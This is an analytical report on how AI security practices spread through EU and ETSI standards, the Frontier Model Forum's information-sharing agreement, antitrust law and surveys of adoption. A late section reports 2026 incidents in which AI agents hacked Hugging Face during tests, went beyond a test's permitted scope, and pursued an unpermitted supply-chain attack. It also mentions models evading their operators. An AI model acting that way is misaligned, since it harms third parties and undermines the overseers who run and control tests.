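The progress of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when the cybersecurity standard might be usable. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft closed on 14 July. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt that standard around New Year and it would gain legal effect through citation in the Official Journal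 in early April 2027, though a more technical draft could easily take longer.

That would have been far too late under the Act's original timetable. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and by then the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems like Cedar's software for ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

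The European Parliament and Council blamed the change on late standards, missing guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Act might therefore have needed more time even if every standard had been finished.

The Commission had proposed that the rules apply within six or 12 months of its deciding that the standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so Cedar may have to comply without the cybersecurity standard if it is delayed again. But a conditional date would have had a worse flaw, because a company that disliked the rules could have postponed them by delaying the standards committee.

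The postponement also gives Cedar 16 more months to release software that can remain exempt from the new requirements after the deadline. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the deadline, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. AI companies tend to make such changes often.

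Delay does more harm when a law depends on the standards. If CoSAI publishes a guide late, companies only go without that guide for a while. The delay in the European standards helped postpone a legal duty to make high-risk AI systems secure, even for companies that would never have read the standards.

### Why a slower committee can still do better

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, give the classic economic argument that a slow committee can be worth the wait. They compare ways for firms with competing technologies to settle on one. In a committee, the firms negotiate before any of them makes a choice it can't undo. In the market, they don't talk, and they end up with one standard only if one firm commits first and the rest follow. *Multi-mode standardisation*, by Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, describes the conflict as a "battle of the sexes",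 a game in which every player prefers agreement to disagreement but wants it on its own terms.

The following numbers are illustrative and not from Farrell and Saloner's paper. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have each designed a format for signing models. If both adopt the same format, the firm that designed it earns 10 and the other earns 7. If each commits to its own format, customers buy neither and both firms earn 0. Every round that passes without a decision costs each firm 2.

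In the market, each firm decides every round whether to commit to its own format or wait. Nothing tells them which should lead, so suppose each commits with a probability of one half. Committing then earns 10 if the other firm waits and 0 if it commits too:

*½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5*

Waiting earns 7 if the other firm commits. If it also waits, both pay 2 and face the same game, which is worth 5, again:

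*½ × 7 + ½ × (5 − 2) = 5*

The two choices are worth the same, so neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour. The market settles quickly, but in a third of cases the firms commit in the same round and end up with incompatible formats.

In the committee, each firm either insists on its own format or gives way. They agree when exactly one gives way, and otherwise meet again. Here the balance comes when each gives way with a probability of one third. The game is then worth 6 to each firm:

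*Giving way: ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × (6 − 2) = 6*

*Insisting: ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (6 − 2) = 6*

The committee always reaches agreement eventually, but it takes longer than the market because a firm risks little by insisting on its preferred standard. The firm may get its way in the next round, and at worst the negotiation lasts one more round. Farrell and Saloner use the economists' names for these contests, "grab-the-dollar" for the market and "war of attrition" for the committee.

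Farrell and Saloner also consider a mixture, in which firms negotiate but may go ahead alone. In the example, each firm can then insist, give way or commit in any round.

| Method | Chance of ending with one format | Average rounds lost | Average payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 67% | 0.3 | 5 |
| Committee | 100% | 1.25 | 6 |
| Mixture | 84% | 0.3 | 6.5 |

The order of the payoffs matches Farrell and Saloner's general result. They found that the committee is slower than the market but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it does better overall even when speed is valued. Less obviously, they also found that the committee does better if firms can also act alone. In the example, a firm that commits can end a deadlock, and the benefit of less delay outweighs the losses from occasional clashes.

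Standards often come out of both markets and committees. Wiegmann and colleagues list Ethernet and the DVD as examples. MCP also fits, since Anthropic released it alone, other companies adopted it, and a foundation later took it over.

### What changes for a security measure

The model fits signing formats well, but its numbers would be different for most security measures. Suppose Alder stops its agents from sending email after they read outside material, while Birch has a person approve each message. Both companies' customers are safer, even though the methods differ. The firms no longer earn 0 by going separate ways and may earn nearly as much as they would by agreeing, so they gain little by waiting for a committee to choose between their methods.

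A company also has less reason to follow a leader in adopting a protective measure than in adopting a format. Birch would adopt Alder's signing format because it would otherwise earn nothing. But a protective measure might cost Birch 3, save Birch 2 and save other people 4. The measure is worth having because it saves 6 in total, but Birch loses 1 by adopting it, whatever Alder does. Discussion in a committee doesn't change Birch's incentive, but a bank does if it refuses to buy from Birch without the measure.

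When two companies argue over a format, they suffer much of the harm from the delay themselves, which gives them a reason to settle. If the argument is over a defence, however, attackers can exploit the weakness in the meantime and customers suffer part of the damage, so delegates may be more patient than the public would like.

A formal committee can therefore justify its slowness on protective measures only by providing something other than agreement between firms. It might produce a text that banks and governments are willing to require, or give outsiders time to find mistakes. Companies can defend their systems in the meantime.

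### How commercial interests slowed the internet's standards

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested whether the kind of contest Farrell and Saloner modelled slows committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no national votes. Its working groups approve a standard by "rough consensus", meaning the support of well over half of the active participants. The share of participants from private-sector organisations rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, as the internet became commercial.

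Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the share of .com and .net organisations on a working group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A group with more commercial participants might be slow because its technical problem was harder. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with another type of IETF document, which presents experimental ideas or useful information without being endorsed as a standard. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed the standards but not the other documents, the likely cause was conflict over the standards.

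Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents, or about eight months over the 30-point rise of the 1990s. The estimate fell to 5.4 days a point when he compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors moving a controversial draft off the standards track. The added delay over the decade was therefore between about five months and a year.

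The effect was largest for standards close to applications, where innovation was fastest and companies had more proprietary technology to protect. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer than those without one, again relative to the unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests such authors find it harder to offer concessions that large companies want.

The average IETF standard took 774 days, or just over 25 months, from first draft to final revision. That is well within the range Roberts and Ziosi give for ISO, although the IETF has a reputation for being agile.

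### Settling disputes before the formal committee meets

Companies can try to avoid these delays by first resolving their disagreements in a smaller group. Baron and Pohlmann, in *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, studied consortia that work alongside formal bodies on information and communication technology. They asked whether companies use these consortia to settle differences with rivals or to join with allies against them.

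Baron and Pohlmann used the technical classifications of each company's standard-related patents to see whose work overlapped. Companies that specialised in the same components were more likely to belong to the same consortium, and consortia were more likely to form where technological rivalry was strong. Baron and Pohlmann suggest that a major function of consortia is to settle conflicts and avoid duplicated research before the formal body has to decide.

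These findings concern who joins a consortium, not how much time it saves. A consortium may only move the argument earlier. For example, SPDX passed through ISO and IEC almost unchanged, but companies had already spent ten years on it. The formal stage may also go faster because outsiders have less chance to object. Baron and Pohlmann warn that powerful groups could use consortia to bypass the formal bodies' inclusive procedures.

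### Where the time goes

Formal procedure adds time. National organisations had 12 weeks to vote and comment on EN 18286, and ETSI's approval procedure took about three months. A consortium can skip such steps, but they take only a few months in projects that can last more than two years. The cybersecurity draft for the AI Act spent about 19 months in preparation before its enquiry began, and a consortium writing the same text would also have needed time to draft and debate it.

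Involving more people probably slows the process too. van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, argues that a larger group has more technologies to choose between and more delegates with a reason to stall. Members from different backgrounds may also need time to agree on basic terms. His argument is mostly theoretical, but the European bodies acted in line with it. They describe their AI committee as having the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation, but they gave the drafting to a small group when they needed to hurry.

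Disagreements can delay consortia too. Van Wegberg recounts how the DVD consortium combined a format from Philips, Sony and 3M with another from Toshiba and Time Warner, after disagreements that delayed the first products.

He also says a committee can save time by agreeing on only some conditions for a standard and leaving the rest open. ETSI's standard is general in this way, while the cybersecurity draft for the AI Act is more specific, which may be part of why ETSI finished first. But the AI Act draft also has greater legal weight, so these two cases don't show how much of the difference in timing comes from the level of detail.

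Simcoe's study is the best guide here because it compares documents within one body, under one set of rules. That body took months longer as more money came to depend on the outcome. Formal bodies are therefore slow partly because they attract high-stakes disputes. If regulators gave CoSAI's guidance the legal effect of a harmonised standard, its members would have much more reason to fight over the wording, and CoSAI would probably work more slowly.

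Some of this delay is avoidable. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) find in a theoretical model that a neutral party with no special knowledge can improve the outcome by breaking deadlocks. A government institute could do this for AI security if companies accepted it as neutral. Its help would be most useful for formats and definitions, where almost any reasonable decision is better than none.

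### Whether faster documents contain more mistakes

Farrell and Simcoe explain one way the formal route's extra time could improve a text. If only the sponsor of a proposal knows how good it is, a long dispute can favour the better proposal, because its sponsor has more reason to hold out. But they also find that choosing a proposal at random straight away is sometimes better, since the improvement may not be worth the wait.

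In earlier versions of his study, Simcoe found that the slower IETF standards received more citations, while the slower unendorsed documents did not. The slower standards may have been better, or they may have been more important, which would have led people both to cite them more and to argue over them longer.

Delay and error can have the same cause. Baron and Pohlmann cite an EU study in which practitioners described how companies' vested interests held up standards or introduced technical errors. If a committee takes an extra year because its members are bargaining over whose technology to include, that time doesn't go toward checking the text.

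None of these findings measures how many errors fast and slow documents contain, and the AI security documents are too new for such a comparison. Quick revisions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic changed Project Glasswing's disclosure rules after about five weeks, which suggests that the original rules were too strict, but also that partners didn't have to follow them for long. A company that finds a mistake in a European Standard may have to wait much longer for a correction.

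The AI Act standards could provide better evidence. For any standard that skips its final vote, CEN-CENELEC will not address the enquiry comments until the next version. Anyone can then compare the two versions and count the mistakes the committee left in the first one to save time.

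## Whether competing companies share what matters

Private channels spread a practice quickly only if the company that discovers it tells its competitors. In the imagined case, Alder called Birch, although the two sell similar products and Alder might have won customers by keeping quiet. Real frontier developers face the same choice, and some have had a formal agreement for exchanging warnings since March 2025.

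### When a warning pays

Suppose Alder finds a weakness that its agents share with Birch's. Warning Birch would cost Alder $3 million, counting engineers' time, legal advice and the risk that news of the weakness reaches customers or attackers. Without a warning, Birch has a one in five chance of a breach that would cost it $50 million. If the warning removes that risk, it is worth $10 million to Birch. These figures are illustrative.

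If Birch had a breach, some of its customers would switch to Alder, bringing Alder 10 in new business. Others might lose faith in AI agents altogether, and Alder would then lose business of its own. Alder's choice depends on how large that loss is.

| How customers react to a breach at Birch | Business Alder loses | Business Alder wins | Alder's gain from warning Birch | Gain to both companies together |
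|---|---|---|---|---|
| They blame only Birch | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Some lose faith in all agents | 20 | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Many lose faith in all agents | 40 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

In the last row, a breach at Birch would cost Alder 30 overall. The warning removes a one in five chance of that loss, at a cost of 3:

*⅕ × (40 − 10) − 3 = 3*

Alder profits from warning Birch only if a breach at Birch would cost Alder more than 15 overall. Yet a warning would benefit the two companies combined in every row, so they miss out on that gain when Alder stays silent in the first two.

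Reciprocity can give competitors a reason to share. In the middle row, if each company finds one such weakness a year and both share, each gains 10 from the other's warning and loses 1 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 9. A company that receives a warning but doesn't share its own gains 10 that year, but if its partner then stops sharing too, it gives up 9 in every later year. Two companies that expect to keep dealing with each other should therefore share.

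Birch can't tell whether Alder is withholding findings, because a year in which Alder shares nothing may mean that it found nothing. The problem is worse in a group of six, because the others are unlikely to end a useful exchange over one silent member.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used a theoretical model to show that firms that share security information can reach a given level of security for less money. But each firm also spends less on security because it benefits from what others learn, so overall security can rise or fall. Without an incentive to honor a sharing agreement, each firm in the model tries to use the others' information while withholding its own.

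Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, also a theoretical study, they found that sharing encourages firms to spend more on security and is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes. In their model, security makes customers more willing to buy and one firm's efforts can help the other, which helps explain a result that would seem odd if rivals profited from each other's breaches. The model is therefore closer to the last row of the table than to the first. The two papers leave open which row describes frontier developers.

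### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel for sharing information between frontier developers, which it had a mandate to set up when it launched in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. It also tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found, and notified researchers at the other firms. All the members then signed the agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 (*FMF Information Sharing*).

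The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Alder belonged to the Forum, an exchange would go roughly as follows.

1. Alder decides whether to share, since the agreement is voluntary.
2. Alder checks that the information fits one of three categories. The first is weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned data. Another is threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and how. The last is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own.
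3. Alder passes the information through the Forum's confidential channel, whose legal and technical rules are meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.
4. The other members may use it only for nine listed purposes, all to do with safety and security. They include detecting threats, testing models and fixing flaws in their own systems.

The last step makes it less risky for a company to reveal a weakness. Birch could use Alder's warning to repair its own agents, but not to persuade Alder's customers to leave. The agreement does less to prevent free riding, because the Forum has not described any minimum contribution for members.

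The Frontier Model Forum set out these purposes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It acknowledged that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulator's penalty or a lawsuit. It also defended the narrow scope, arguing that engineers working on the same problem get information they can use without being swamped by the rest.

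### What the members say they shared

The Frontier Model Forum published the first report on results, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, in February 2026. The Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

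Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that all six members were party to the agreement. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and wanted to know when information they volunteer to the government might become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

These accounts make it likely that members exchanged something useful. A rival's testers need collections of jailbreaks, for instance, which a public consortium could not post. But the Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, which members sent them or what anyone fixed as a result. The public accounts would look the same if one company had supplied nearly everything, or if members had held back their most valuable findings.

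Although unrepaired weaknesses have to stay secret, the Forum could publish how many members contributed in a year, how many warnings they sent and how long the recipients took to act, without revealing any weakness or naming any company. Those figures would be good evidence of whether rivals share information or mostly receive it.

### When a copier threatens everyone

The best-documented exchange concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. In adversarial distillation, an outsider collects the teacher's answers on a large scale, in violation of the provider's terms of service. The outsider can then reproduce some of the teacher's capabilities without access to its weights, usually without its safeguards.

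In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly described attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), US officials estimate that this copying costs American companies billions of dollars in profit a year.

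This case resembles the last row of the table. If someone copies Birch's model and sells a cheaper one, Alder also loses customers to the copy, so it doesn't benefit from Birch's loss. The companies also need each other's evidence, because someone who spreads requests over several developers may look harmless to each of them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* repeats a think tank's list of what they could usefully compare, including signs of suspicious accounts, the sources of their traffic, patterns of use and hashed prompts.

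Even here, the exchange was limited. Just Security quotes Meserole as testifying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which was about detection, but it suggests much less cooperation than the headline did.

The copying continued, and US companies were still warning the authorities about it in September, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. He writes that direct attempts may be easy to block, but that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent. A developer that watches only its own accounts would have trouble noticing this, because the customers who had those conversations may have done nothing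 unusual.

### Competition law

Competition law does not forbid rivals from warning each other about attacks. US courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without that weighing. Sharing information about a jailbreak is very different from either. Data on how much each customer buys, which might help catch someone copying a model, is closer to the information that companies could use to coordinate prices.

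In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement to reassure companies that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cybersecurity. The Washington national security think tank FDD (2026) points out that the statement excluded information that could reveal business details or affect prices. FDD says this exception has left AI companies cautious, because work on distillation could involve large amounts of user data.

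In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, another source of reassurance for companies. The Justice Department has since asked for comments on possible new guidance, including on data sharing. Even new federal guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, from the law firm Wiley, lists information sharing among the subjects that state enforcers are watching.

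Legal uncertainty alone can stop companies from sharing information. An engineer who wants to call a competitor has to ask a lawyer first, and the lawyer will be blamed if the call leads to a lawsuit but not if the call never happens. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately cite their lawyers' concerns. The FTC and the Justice Department will give an opinion on a specific plan, but they often take months. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic has said that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

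There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. The Just Security article is by advocates who developed their own legislative proposal and support a bill that would grant protection, though it concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help its competitors can also cite the law as an excuse. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

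### The law that protects sharing about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about ordinary cyber threats with the government and with each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the act's protections, which cover liability and competition law, keep the information out of public records requests, and restrict how regulators may use it.

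After its original ten-year term ended, the Act lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech, which has little to do with sharing threat information.

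The lapses are a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. Companies that already trust each other thus seem to keep sharing without secure legal protection, at least for a while. AI developers are mostly just starting to share, so the uncertainty probably does more harm in their case.

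Commentators disagree about whether the Act covers AI. Just Security says that it does not cover the current set of risks. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation. An attempt to break into the servers that hold model weights looks like a conventional cyber threat, but a model that has learned to evade its operators doesn't, and neither does a customer who pays for millions of answers to copy the model.

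### Why a new exemption has met resistance

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would fill the gap. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious loss of human control over AI. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of these risks.

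The bill would also let companies agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they told the Justice Department first. This goes much further than letting them exchange warnings, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products is close to the output restrictions that courts condemn outright. Separately, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

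Most of the opposition concerns slowdowns. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, although in April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. In mid-November, the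 U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed an exemption at all.

| Measure | What it offers AI companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of 2014 | Reassurance about sharing on cybersecurity, with an exception for sensitive business information | No equivalent for AI |
| General guidelines of 2000 | Advice on all kinds of collaboration | Withdrawn; agencies considering a replacement |
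| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Legal protection for sharing about cyber threats | In force until 11 December |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protection for sharing about AI risks and for agreed delays | A bill |

A law limited to warnings and technical help would avoid most of these objections, because a company can tell a rival about a jailbreak without holding back a product. By combining the two requests, the bill's supporters have made the easier one depend on the harder one. The same uncertainty affects joint bodies such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

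### How older exchanges fared

Companies in banking, electricity and other industries have long run information sharing and analysis centres, where members pool warnings about attacks. The US government began encouraging these centres in 1998. They rarely publish how many members contribute warnings and how many only receive them, so the Frontier Model Forum's silence on this is not unusual.

The 2015 Act created a government programme in which computers automatically exchange technical signs of an attack. Marks (2018), in *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Share Cyber Threat Info with Homeland Security*, found that six organisations outside the federal government were contributing these signs, while about 190 were receiving them. By then, companies had been legally protected for two and a half years. The figure may understate how many companies took part indirectly, because a contributor can pass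 on warnings from many others. It still suggests that removing legal risk doesn't give a company a reason to contribute.

The Forum has advantages over that programme. Its six developers can get to know each other, and all of them employ people to find weaknesses, whereas many of the programme's 190 recipients probably had little to offer. Still, the number of recipients who contributed is a reason not to judge an exchange by its membership.

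The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute regularly. In the example with Alder and Birch, this rule would partly solve the problem, because Birch would notice if Alder sent nothing all year. But Alder could still meet its quota with trivial warnings and withhold the important ones. The rule also works better for lists of hostile internet addresses, which security companies collect every day, than for a new way to break into agents, which Alder may find once a year.

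### How lessons from the 2026 incidents travelled

After AI models attacked real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, other developers and testers badly needed to know how it had happened. The incidents therefore show how such lessons spread.

The first warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly claimed responsibility the day after. About five weeks later, it published a technical report, hoping the lessons would help others contain and monitor their models.

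Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 31 July. Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that the breach at Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to review its tests. If so, Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, learned from the breach within ten days of OpenAI's admission, and it could have done so from public news alone.

On 3 August, Britain's AISI privately told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. AISI had a direct relationship with the company and could warn it quickly. But it is much easier for a tester to inform a supplier than for one competitor to warn another. OpenAI later gave a public account and promised to bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers to improve such tests.

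AISI also published its own lessons. It described the changes to its tests and, on 23 October, analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack without permission. Such an attack reaches its target through software or suppliers the target relies on.

Private exchanges leave few traces, so this record is bound to make public reports look more important than they are. The Forum's agreement covers models that act on their own, and OpenAI may have given the other five members details that it left out of its report, but nobody outside the Forum can tell whether it did. The Forum prefers voluntary, private channels for near misses because it worries that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That worry is reasonable, but private channels mean that outsiders learn of a near miss only if a member decides to tell them.

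Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, and neither are the government institutes and independent firms that test models. The Forum plans to extend its exchange, starting with other frontier developers. Even after that, an organisation in Hugging Face's position would depend on a public report, or on a call from the company whose model had attacked it.

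## Which channel's norms organisations adopt

A private warning or a published standard makes AI systems more secure only if organisations act on it. Evidence of whether they do comes from surveys, companies' security pages, outside assessments and the history of older security rules. Formal standards do well in the sources that are easiest to count, but governments and customers have pushed hard for some of them, and a practice that one company learned from another in confidence would barely show up in any of these sources.

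### Awareness and reference

Most of the 50 AI security firms that DSIT surveyed had heard of the British code of practice and the ETSI standard, and about half referred to each in their work. Before mentioning either document, DSIT's consultants asked the firms which guidance they used, so the answers also allow a rough comparison of the channels.

| Guidance the firms used | Where it comes from | Share of firms |
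|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidance | Government | 58% |
| The firm's own internal processes | The firm | 54% |
| AI Security Code of Practice | Government | 50% |
| ETSI standard | Formal standards body | 48% |
| OWASP guidelines | Open community | 10% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Formal standards bodies | 4% |

ETSI's standard ranked far above OWASP's guidelines, but ISO/IEC 42001 ranked below them, so formal status can't be the whole explanation. ETSI had the British government's help, and over 40% of the firms that knew of its standard had heard of it from DSIT or the NCSC.

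DSIT's recruitment of respondents may have helped too. It advertised the survey in its own cyber security newsletter and sent industry bodies a letter of endorsement, so firms that already followed DSIT's work were more likely to take part. The consultants also acknowledge that firms may give flattering answers to a government client. They reached almost half of the 111 firms they believed to be in the market, but say the sample is not statistically representative.

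The 10% figure for OWASP is probably too low. The consultants list it among "other sources" that firms volunteered, which suggests it wasn't one of the survey's standard answers. A firm can also use OWASP's material without naming it, because ETSI's standard repeatedly refers readers to it. Some respondents to the wider survey, which included 200 software security firms, expected the government's codes to have little influence because they already worked to frameworks like OWASP's.

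Even the firms that knew the British documents expected only a moderate effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the documents' expected influence on their services at 6.1 on average, and the most common rating was 5. Some wanted clearer requirements or more enforcement.

Frontier developers refer to norms from several channels at once. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum in a single sentence. xAI is not one of the Forum's six members, so the Forum's published work has reached at least one outside competitor. But a company can cite these norms in a policy without changing anything else.

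### Implementation

Businesses that use AI had done much less than the security firms' answers might suggest. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered 350 British businesses, interviewed by phone in January and February 2024. Of the 239 that were using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI and another 13% were unsure. Ordinary security was better established, since 72% of all 350 businesses had a formal policy on cyber risks.

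The survey came before both the British code and the ETSI standard, so it can't show whether either has worked. When interviewers asked businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% didn't know. Suppliers with customers like these would have had little commercial reason at the time to adopt any AI security norm. Expectations among businesses as a whole may have been even lower, because only 3% of those on the call list completed an interview, and people who had thought about the subject were probably more willing to talk.

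For frontier developers, the best public evidence is their safety frameworks, documents describing how a company plans to manage severe risks from its models. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks typically include measures to protect model weights from outsiders. No formal standards body initiated them. Companies published them after a government summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum has issued guidance on writing them.

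Developers were quick to adopt frameworks but slow to adopt the best practices in one another's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against risk management criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The frameworks are public, so any developer could have copied its rivals' best practices, but most had not. This suggests that publishing good security practices is not enough to make them spread, although the scores cover risk management in general rather than security alone.

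Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. For example, if Alder promises "appropriate" protection for its weights, an outsider can't tell if it breaks that promise.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier set of promises more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues divided that commitment into three yes-or-no questions: whether there was evidence of cybersecurity practices for the weights, of a programme to detect insider threats, and of limits on which staff could access the weights.

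The companies averaged 17% on weight security, or about eight yeses out of a possible 48, well below their 53% average across all eight commitments. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on weight security.

A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, not that the company had none. They used only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a developer may have good reason not to describe how it watches for spies. Some of the companies also largely don't develop models, so the commitment suited them badly. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could not verify the commitment, but much weaker evidence that companies had broken it.

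Later assessments have not closed this gap. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were limited, partly because little information was public and there were no standardised external audits. In July, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. On safety frameworks, the panel gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. It did not grade security separately.

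The index shows that companies can retreat from norms they have adopted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Companies can change norms they wrote themselves. A survey taken the year before would have counted all four as adopters.

### Verified compliance

Several frontier developers hold certificates from outside assessors. The most common are for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for managing information security in general.

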